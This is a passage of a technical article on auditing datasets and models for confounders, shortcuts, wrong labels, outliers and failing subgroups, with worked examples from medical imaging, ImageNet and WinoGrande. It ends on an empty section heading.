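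Data from a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network correctly classified all 6,254 test images of portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from either an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% for the inpatient images and 32.8% for the emergency images. The researchers later learned that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

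### Scanners and hip fractures

In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) studied 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. They had records of five variables about the patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about hospital procedures, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. They could predict all of these from the X-ray better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the model of scanner, 0.79 for a priority order and 0.78 for a fracture. A model given only the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

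The researchers built several test sets to find out whether the image model was detecting fractures or just these other variables. They paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, taken from a similar patient, and matched the pairs more closely in each successive set.

| What the selected X-rays had in common with the fracture X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
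| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

Once the patients and procedures matched, the model performed close to chance. Matching only on age and sex, often the only variables a public dataset provides, would not have revealed this.

The result is weaker evidence about image models in general. Badgeley and colleagues used a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised the network's activations in ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor, among all the recorded variables, of eight of those ten numbers, so the classifier had little other information to use. The researchers ran the same test on a hip-fracture detector from Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching. That detector used higher-resolution images and zoomed in on the hip joint. Its patients all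 came from emergency departments, where fractures were less strongly linked to the other variables, and there were fewer variables to match.

Patient variables such as a recent fall do predict fractures, but a model that picks them up from the image can cause problems when a doctor combines its output with other information. A doctor who knows about the fall and treats the output as separate evidence will count the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together, a small loss that doctors would have no way of knowing about.

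### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained detectors on data in which the source of an X-ray completely determined its label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* recreated a typical dataset, with positive examples from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and negative examples from the NIH's collection of 112,120. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this "worst-case confounding" allows a system to "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

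The network did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. A network trained on the Valencia data, where both positive and negative X-rays came from one region, also did poorly on outside data. To test other explanations, the researchers tried simpler models and, separately, counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The problem persisted in both tests.

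The first step in identifying the confounders was to make heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The baselines here were real X-rays of people without COVID-19. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

The researchers next trained two generative networks, one to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and the other to do the reverse. During training, another network was trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. Converting an image and then converting it back also had to reproduce the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generators altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders. These images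 are easier to interpret than a heatmap because they show how a region differs as well as where it is. On their own, they only show differences between the two groups of X-rays, so the researchers gave the altered images to the COVID-19 detector, and its prediction reliably changed.

Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which is about a millionfold increase in the odds. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network could rely on markers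 and positioning, but not how often it did.

The researchers conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for less than half of the network's performance. Half of that performance disappeared on outside data, and positioning could explain part of the rest because it differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets. Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much positioning contributed.

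Confounding in COVID-19 data could also affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each specialise in one property, such as sharpness or contrast. Both properties helped to separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an open dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither helped in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

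### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

Someone who already suspects the scanner or the patient's sex can test for it by name. The simplest way is a linear probe, which tries to predict the concept from the activations of one layer:

ĉ = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one image, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. The researcher chooses w and b to fit examples with and without the concept, then scores the probe on new examples. A high score means the concept is decodable from the activations.

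In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which also takes the model's output into account. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept and scale its weights to length 1. The result, v, is the concept activation vector. Moving the activations in this direction makes them more typical of images with the concept.
2. For each image x in a class, calculate S(x) = ∇f(h) · v, where f is the model's score for that class. If S(x) is positive, a small step towards the concept raises the score.
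3. Calculate the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

If a step towards "has a hospital tag" raises the "young child" score for 180 of 200 young children, the TCAV score is 0.9. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

Both methods can mislead when a concept is decodable only because it correlates with something else. In the earlier example of 1,000 hand radiographs, 180 of the 200 young children and 40 of the 800 older patients have a tag. If a model judged age perfectly from the bones and its activations contained no trace of the tags, a probe could still "detect" tags by answering "tag" for every hand with immature bones. It would be right for the 180 tagged children and the 760 untagged older patients, an accuracy of 94%. Its weights would point towards immature bones, so a step in that direction would raise the "young child" score for every image.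 The TCAV score for the tag would therefore be 1, the highest possible, even though the tag has no effect on the model.

This also happens in real data. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appeared almost exclusively on men. The concept vectors for beards and neckties were nearly the same, and when researchers used the necktie vector to edit generated faces, it also added moustaches. Other studies in the review found that TCAV scores can change considerably with the choice of examples or between neighbouring layers. Adebayo and colleagues, who also tested TCAV with users, recommend it only when people know the suspicious concept in advance and test it against the class it is linked to.

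### ICON decomposition

Rane and colleagues argue that the underlying mistake is testing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON (short for "independent canonical concepts"), analyzes all the concepts together and estimates how much of the variation in a layer each one explains after accounting for the other concepts and the correct answer.

1. Run the model on images that it did not train on. Record one layer's activations in a table H, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Record the concepts in a second table C, and add the correct answer as another column. Rescale every column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
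2. Apply partial least squares. This finds a weighted sum of the columns of H and a weighted sum of the columns of C that vary together as much as possible. In symbols, it maximises Cov(Hu, Cv), where the weight lists u and v each have length 1. Subtract what each sum explains from its own table and repeat, until a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
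3. For each pair, calculate the share of the layer's variance that the concepts explain: ‖γ‖² Var(Hu) R² / Var(H). Here γ measures how strongly each unit follows Hu, and R² is the share of the variance in Hu that a regression on the concepts can explain.
4. Divide this share among the concepts one at a time. Start with the concept that has the largest squared weight in v, and give each later concept credit only for the additional variance it explains.
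5. Add up each concept's credit over all the pairs. The rest is the unexplained share, so that the concepts, the correct answer and the unexplained share always add up to 1.

The fourth step removes most false alarms. Suppose Hu has a correlation of 0.8 with sex and 0.4 with income, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.5. Scored separately, sex would explain 0.8² = 64% of the variance in Hu and income 0.4² = 16%. ICON starts with sex, which gets 64%. Income then adds nothing, because its correlation with sex fully accounts for its correlation with Hu (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The remaining 36% is counted as unexplained.

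If income had gone first, it would have kept its 16% and sex would have received 48%. The data cannot show which concept should get the shared part. Rane and colleagues chose to give it to the stronger concept to reduce false alarms. As a result, ICON can miss a concept the model does use if a stronger one correlates with it.

To measure ICON's accuracy, the researchers generated artificial images and controlled what influenced what. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images and 85 did not, but 60 of those 85 correlated with one that did. The researchers trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that came from changing it. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so an error of 0.34 means that a method assigned about a third of the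 importance to the wrong concepts.

| Layer | Error of ICON | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The other methods included probes, two versions of TCAV and four standard statistical measures. When the correlation between irrelevant concepts and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's estimates hardly changed.

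However, a concept can be important in an inner layer without the model relying on it for its answer. Two layers before the output, concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the answer had between 72% and 84% of the true importance, compared with 1% to 2% at the output. Reliance is therefore best measured at the output, where an ordinary regression did as well as ICON. The regression measured how much worse the prediction of the output became when one concept was left out. ICON's advantages are that it can follow a concept from layer to layer and needs few images. One layer before the output, its results levelled off at about 250 images, while the regression needed about 5,000 to match them.

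### Skin cancer, binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues next used real photographs of skin conditions. They trained ten networks, adding the outline of a microscope lens to a different share of the melanoma images for each, from 0% to 90%. ICON gave the lens almost no importance at the output of the network trained without lenses and 43% at the output of the one trained with the most. These percentages leave out the unexplained share.

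They then tested the clean network on images in which the lens predicted melanoma increasingly well. In the network's last two layers, ICON always gave the lens less than 1% of the importance. The probe's figure rose to 12% as the correlation strengthened, although the network had not changed. The two versions of TCAV also gave the lens substantial importance.

Rane and colleagues assumed that the right answer was zero because the clean network was trained on images without the lens. But an object that was absent from training can still affect a network's output. Adding the lens to images and counting how many predictions changed would have been a more direct check.

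Their study of binge drinking does include an independent check. They trained a network to tell people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never binge drink, using brain scans of middle-aged and older people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It was right 60.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That could suggest that binge drinking leaves a visible mark on the brain. But men and women differ both in their brain scans and in how often they binge drink:

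```
brain scan ← sex → binge drinking
```

According to ICON, sex explained more of the network's output than any other concept, and binge drinking explained almost nothing more. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave importance to binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction too, so it was unclear what the network had learned. The researchers trained a new network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the original advantage over guessing. The remaining 3.3 points above chance could come from the effects of alcohol or from another confounder.

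ICON can also suggest that a model is sound. A network that estimated age from brain scans was off by an average of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's output to age and less than 1% to the other listed concepts, leaving about 22% unattributed. Apart from age, the probe's top concept was employment status, an obvious false alarm because retired people tend to be older.

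For six of the eight concepts that ICON or the probe had ranked highest after age, the researchers built a test set in which the concept no longer correlated with age. The network's error hardly changed on any of these sets. They could not do this for employment status, because the youngest group included no retired people. In a more sensitive statistical test, three concepts had small links to the network's output that age and the other concepts did not explain. These were the three that ICON had ranked highest after age: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol.

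ICON only measures correlations, and Rane and colleagues advise users to confirm its findings with targeted tests. It also needs a list of concepts, and someone has to annotate each of them for a few hundred images. A large unexplained share may mean that the list is incomplete, though it doesn't show what is missing, or that the network represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture. In the skin-cancer networks, the unexplained share was around 80% or more in every inner layer and roughly 40% to 55% at the output, so it would be hard to know how large a share should cause concern.

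Such a list could easily omit a confounder like the inverted colours at Mount Sinai. ICON might have detected them if someone had recorded the scanner's manufacturer. According to Badgeley and colleagues, the largest public collections of medical X-rays in 2018 did not include scanner details or hospital procedures.

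## Outliers and wrong labels

Individual examples can be ranked by how badly they fit the rest of the data, without the list of concepts that ICON needs. The simplest ranking uses the loss, the penalty that training assigns to a model's answer on one example. For a classifier, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and 5% gives a loss of about 3.

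Very different examples can have the same high loss. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of only 5% to the recorded label of each of three photographs. The first shows a cheetah labelled "tiger", which is a label error and needs a new label. The second shows a runway from the pilot's seat, labelled "airliner", which is a valid outlier and should stay as it is. The third shows a dog on a sofa, labelled "sofa". It is ambiguous because more than one label is defensible, so somebody has to decide what the labels are supposed to mean.

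*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) counts wrong labels and hard images among the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which annotators had since relabelled from scratch. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. Among the images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, and only 11% had a correct label and a single object. Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the classifiers gave the recorded label. Among the same number of lowest-ranked images, 58% had wrong labels. A loss ranking is therefore a good place to start looking for errors, but deleting everything at the top would discard many valid images.

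### Influence functions

Training-data attribution instead ranks examples by how much each one affects the model. Measuring this directly requires removing an example, retraining and comparing the results, which is far too slow for a large dataset. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a faster method from statistics. Let θ be the model's parameters, L(z, θ) the loss on example z, and R(θ) the average loss over n training examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R.

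1. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to −1/n removes the example.
2. At the new minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. At the old minimum, the gradient of R alone was zero. If the parameters shift by a small amount Δ, the gradient of R changes by about HΔ, where the Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. This gives HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
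3. Solve for the shift: Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Multiply the shift by the gradient of the loss on a test example. With ε = −1/n, removing z changes the test loss by about

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive result means the test loss would rise without z, so z was helpful. Examples with a high loss tend to have large gradients and therefore a lot of influence. The inverse Hessian increases the influence of unusual examples because it is large in directions where few other examples constrain the model.

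The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too big to write out for a large network. Koh and Liang approximated its product with the gradient instead. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a convolutional network that had not finished training, the correlation between estimates and retraining results was 0.86. This network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about modern models.

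### One wrong label among ten hands

If the test example is z itself, the formula gives its self-influence, which is how much the loss on z would rise if z were missing from the training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that self-influence exposes wrong labels because a wrongly labelled example is usually the only one that leads the model to predict its label, so the loss on it rises when it is removed. Removing an example that resembles many others hardly matters, because the model learns the same thing from the rest.

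Suppose we have ten hand radiographs, with x = −1 for immature bones and x = 1 for mature ones. The label y is −1 for "young child" and 1 for "older". All five immature hands are labeled "young child". Of the five mature hands, four are labeled "older" and one is mislabeled "young child". The model predicts θx, and its loss is ½(y − θx)². The best value of θ is 0.8, and H is 1.

The gradient is −0.2 for each of the nine correct examples, so each has a self-influence of 0.2²/10 = 0.004. The gradient for the wrongly labeled example is 1.8, so its self-influence is 1.8²/10 = 0.324, which is 81 times as high. Retraining without the wrongly labeled example raises θ to 1 and increases the loss on that example from 1.62 to 2, an actual rise of 0.38.

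The ranking works here, but it doesn't prove that the label is wrong. A correctly labeled young child whose bones had matured early would have the same measurement, the same label and the same self-influence of 0.324.

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, avoids the Hessian. A training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size. This lowers the loss on another example z′ by about η∇L(z) · ∇L(z′). TracIn adds up these reductions, using copies of the model saved during training:

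TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

For self-influence, z′ is again z. The table applies this to the ten hands, with a step size of 0.1.

| Saved value of θ | Each correct label | The wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.324 |
| Sum | 0.129 | 0.649 |

The copy from the start of training is useless here because the model has not yet learned what a normal label looks like. In a large network, a very late copy can be uninformative too. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to the most plausible wrong class. The network eventually matched 99.6% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, so the final loss would barely have distinguished them from the correct ones. TracIn, using copies from throughout training, placed more than 80% of the wrong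 labels in the first fifth of its ranking. Influence functions, restricted to the network's last layer to make the Hessian manageable, placed less than half there.

To find those 80%, a person would have to check 10,000 images, and only a little over 4,000 of them would have a wrong label. The planted errors also had no common cause. If one clinic recorded every hand of a certain kind as "young child", those examples would reinforce each other's label, so each would have low self-influence.

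### Influence in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, with the loss curving upwards in every direction around it. But large networks have many equally good sets of parameters, and developers usually stop training before the network reaches any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian may then have no inverse, which leaves the formula undefined. In practice, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate in small networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and very imprecise on ImageNet. Their quality also depended on the training settings and the choice of test example.

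Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined those experiments and the measures that researchers use to check influence estimates. A more fundamental reply came from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). In practice, people replace H with G + λI. G is an approximation to the Hessian that never curves downwards, and the small added term λI guarantees an inverse. The 2022 paper shows that the result answers a different question from the one about retraining. It approximates what happens when someone starts from the trained parameters θ₀ and minimises

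(1/n) Σᵢ D(new output i, old output i) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

D measures how much the model's output on a training example has changed. The objective therefore changes how well the model fits z while discouraging changes to its other outputs and its parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation for language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which estimates the influence of whole groups of examples, also judges accuracy against it.

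The reply gives influence estimates a clear meaning, but it does not make them good predictions of how a model would behave if it were retrained without certain examples. A developer who wants to know that still has to retrain the model. Finding wrong labels requires less accuracy, because the errors only have to rank near the top of the list. However, *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work showing that some outliers have very large gradients, which makes gradient-based methods overestimate their influence. A strange but valid example could therefore rank above a mislabeled one.

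### Training dynamics

A cheaper signal is available from ordinary training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability of each example's label after every pass through the data. They called the mean of these probabilities the example's confidence and their standard deviation its variability:

μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ  σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²]

E is the number of passes, and pₑ is the probability after pass e. Plotting the two measures against each other gives a map with three main regions, illustrated here with invented numbers.

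| Region | Probability after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Ambiguous | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hard to learn | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

To test whether wrong labels end up in the hard region, the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which a model must choose the right word for a gap. They then trained a simple classifier on confidence alone, and it identified the flipped examples perfectly.

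Real errors were harder to find. The classifier flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 original examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels, and judged 67% of the flagged examples and 13% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled or ambiguous. If these rates held for the whole dataset, the classifier found about 20 bad examples and missed about 5,000. The sample was too small for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the researchers judged 76% of the flagged examples and 4% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled or ambiguous.

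### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use a model's probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong as well as which ones. The method has four steps:

1. Split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. No model then judges an example whose label it may have memorised.
2. For each class j, average the probability of j over the examples with the label j. This average is the threshold for that class.
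3. Count an example with the label i as probably belonging to class j if its probability for j reaches j's threshold. If several classes qualify, choose the most probable one.
4. Scale these counts to match the number of examples with each label, and use them to estimate the total number of errors. One way to select that many examples is to take those whose recorded label falls furthest behind the most probable alternative.

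Separate thresholds for each class help when a model is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "older" and 0.6 for "young child". A hand labeled "older" with a 65% probability of "young child" counts as a likely error, but a hand labeled "young child" with a 70% probability of "older" does not.

The method assumes that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on the true class. This is reasonable for leopards, which people are more likely to confuse with jaguars than with bathtubs, but less reasonable if annotators mostly mislabel blurred images.

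*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten standard test sets. Five online workers checked each flagged example, and the researchers counted it as an error if fewer than three agreed with the original label. The table gives results for seven of the sets in which workers checked every flagged example.

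| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed | Share of flagged | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| 20 Newsgroups (messages) | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
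| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

The average error rate across all ten sets was at least 3.3%. The true rate may be higher because nobody checked the examples that the method did not flag. Under the relabelling that Guo used, ImageNet's error rate was 11.1%, about twice the ten-set study's estimate for ImageNet, although the two studies defined errors differently.

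Many of the confirmed errors are ambiguous examples. In ImageNet, most workers agreed on the method's suggested replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors. For another 597, most workers saw both the original and the suggested class in the image. Some false alarms were valid outliers, including the view from the cockpit and a tightly cropped sewing machine. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors that confident learning reported in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

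Wrong test labels can affect which model a developer chooses. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced ImageNet's wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and gave the correct answer for those images less often. Correcting the test set did not change the overall ranking of models. But if wrong labels had been six percentage points more common, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

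### Recent results on real errors

Planted errors still make error detection look easier than it is. Annotators for object detection draw a box around each object and name it, so besides choosing the wrong name, they can forget a box or put it in the wrong place. Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, combined automatic error detectors with quick checks by online workers. This recovered hundreds of errors with much less effort than annotating from scratch, but even the best detectors missed up to 66% of the errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several detectors on real errors and found that all of them struggled, unlike in earlier tests on planted errors.

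General-purpose AI models can now also check labels, with uneven results. Guo showed images to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. On ImageNet images that other classifiers had misclassified, 86% of the errors the models reported were real, and they found 68% of all the errors. On random ImageNet images, these figures fell to 68% and 47%. ImageNet-A is a benchmark of photographs chosen because they fooled a classifier. On a sample from it, the two models found only one of the 14 errors a human annotator had identified, so a developer relying on them would have thought almost all the labels were correct.

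### Explaining an outlier detector

When there are no labels to doubt, people can search for outliers with an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual each example is. Factories use such detectors to find defective products after training them only on images of good ones. A simple version measures the distance from a new image x to a training image u:

‖x − u‖² = Σᵢ (xᵢ − uᵢ)²

Each pixel contributes a squared difference, so the score is easy to divide among the pixels. If one pixel differs by 3 and another by 1, the score is 10, and the pixels account for 90% and 10% of it. With many training images, the explanation first divides the score among the images, giving the nearest ones most of it, and then divides each image's share among the pixels.

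*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) extended this approach to three common types of detector. Kernel density estimation scores an image by its distance from the training images. An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds an image, then scores it by how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. A deep one-class model measures distance in a network's activations rather than in pixels. The researchers tested the detectors on MVTec, a collection of product photographs in which annotators had marked the defects. They compared each detector's AUC with the similarity between its heatmaps and the marked defects, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

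| Detector and product | AUC | Similarity of heatmap to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation, wood | 94.7 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 |
| Deep one-class model, toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 |

In the worst case for each detector, kernel density estimation responded mostly to the grain of a piece of wood with small holes in it, and the autoencoder gave a bottle a high score because of fine details near the edge, even though the contamination was large and at the centre. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the design of the detectors more than the data. For example, in images with many pixels, all distances become similar, so kernel density estimation measures little more than the difference from the average image.

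A low similarity could also mean that the heatmap was poor, so the comparison alone does not establish a shortcut. A later study by some of the same researchers, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested a shortcut directly. It explained a distance-based detector's scores by level of detail as well as by pixel, and found that very fine detail in the background contributed to them. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away such detail, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, stresses that cleaner data can stop a detector from flagging defects. Blurring the images before they reached the detector largely solved the problem.

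The same study examined general-purpose image models. The researchers explained why a model treats two images as similar by dividing the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, gave pairs of COVID-19 X-rays high similarity scores because both images had writing on them. A classifier built on its activations was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 40% of the negative X-rays from one of the two data sources, a varied collection from GitHub.

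If such a model were used to search for outliers, it might flag an ordinary chest image with unusual writing and miss a rare disease in an image with the usual writing. Explaining the similarity scores for a few dozen pairs of images would be a sensible check before trusting its list of outliers.

### Deleting the unusual

Automatically deleting the top of the list is risky even with a good ranking, because hard-to-learn examples can be useful for training despite the wrong labels among them. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on the full WinoGrande dataset and on different thirds of it, then tested them on a separate set of similar problems. The model trained on the hard-to-learn third, where wrong labels tend to be more common, got 87.2% right, compared with 86.0% for the full dataset, 85.6% for a random third and 83.9% for the easiest third.

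Deleting examples can also remove a minority group from the data. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data had about 20,000 patients but only 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deliberately removed 20 of the children who had not returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these mistakes, influence functions showed that each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

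Koh and Liang were looking for the cause of the mistake and did not delete the four children's records. A developer who treated high influence as a sign of bad data might have removed all four, leaving the model with no children to learn from. Those records were correct, and the defect was that the other 20 children's records were missing.

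## Class imbalance and missing combinations

Missing records, like those of the 20 children, can leave a class with too few examples to learn from. A small class is easy to find by counting the labels.

A small class encourages shortcuts because irrelevant features can match it by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates how often this happens. Suppose an irrelevant feature is equally likely to be present or absent in any image. The chance that all n images of the rare class have it, or all lack it, is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 2¹⁻ⁿ. That is 1 in 16 for five images and 1 in 512 for ten. Among 1,000 independent features of this kind, about 62 would match a class of five images. Images of the common class help rule out these features because about half of those images match the rare class on any given feature, but adding more of them worsens the imbalance.

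*Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes class imbalance from three problems with attributes, such as the background of a photograph. An attribute can be rare, correlate with the class only in the training data, or be missing from the training data, and counting the examples in each class doesn't reveal any of these problems.

### Cows on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a network that has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most cows appear in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network learns to classify the landscape. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns this into a numerical test problem in which the background matches the animal 95% to 99% of the time. The table applies the 95% figure to 1,000 invented photographs.

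| | Grass | Sand | Total | Accuracy of a model that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 | 500 | 95% |
| Camels | 25 | 475 | 500 | 95% |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 95% |

The model misclassifies all 50 animals on the unusual background, even though the classes and backgrounds are perfectly balanced and accuracy is 95% for each class. You can find this failure only if you record the backgrounds and check each combination of class and background separately.

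Delzer and Bender trained a network on a similar problem, in which background brightness matched the class in 98% of the images. The network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but none of those in the worst combination of class and background. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination, its accuracy was 51.1%. Measuring accuracy on each combination in the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the network had memorised the eight training images of each rare combination and classified them all correctly.

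The effect is usually milder when nobody has strengthened the correlation. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) trained a classifier to label faces "old" or "young" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Women made up 39.5% of the old faces but 55.0% of the mistakes on them, and men made up 31.6% of the young faces but 57.1% of the mistakes. These figures imply that the classifier was wrong about 1.9 times as often for old women as for old men, and 2.9 times as often for young men as for young women.

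Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. CelebA has 40 yes/no labels for each face, which gives 3,120 combinations of values for two labels. The attribute that matters may also not be among the 40.

### Slice discovery

Slice discovery searches for failing groups without a list of attributes. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced a method with three steps:

1. **Embed.** Pass each validation image through a network such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. It converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when the meanings are similar.
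2. **Cluster.** Group the images by embedding, true class and predicted class together. The method chooses the clusters that maximise

   Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) P(zᵢ | j) [P(yᵢ | j) P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

Here P(j) is the share of images in cluster j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, true class and predicted class of image i. If γ is 0, the clusters depend only on appearance. A larger γ more strongly separates cows classified as "cow" from cows classified as "camel".
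3. **Describe.** Average the embeddings in a cluster and subtract the average for its most common class. From a list of thousands of phrases, choose the one whose embedding best matches the result. For cows on sand, the subtraction removes what cows have in common, so the best match might be "beach".

Unlike counting, this method produces a description, which suggests an attribute that nobody had recorded. A person can then record that attribute and fill in the table.

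If a hospital already has patient records, these can replace the phrases. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each recorded attribute in a discovered group with the same attribute in the rest of the dataset. It keeps differences that are statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons and have an effect size of at least 0.3. A group with 50% women, compared with 35% in the rest of the dataset, would just meet the effect size threshold. The comparison cannot include attributes that are missing from the records.

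### How often the methods find a planted group

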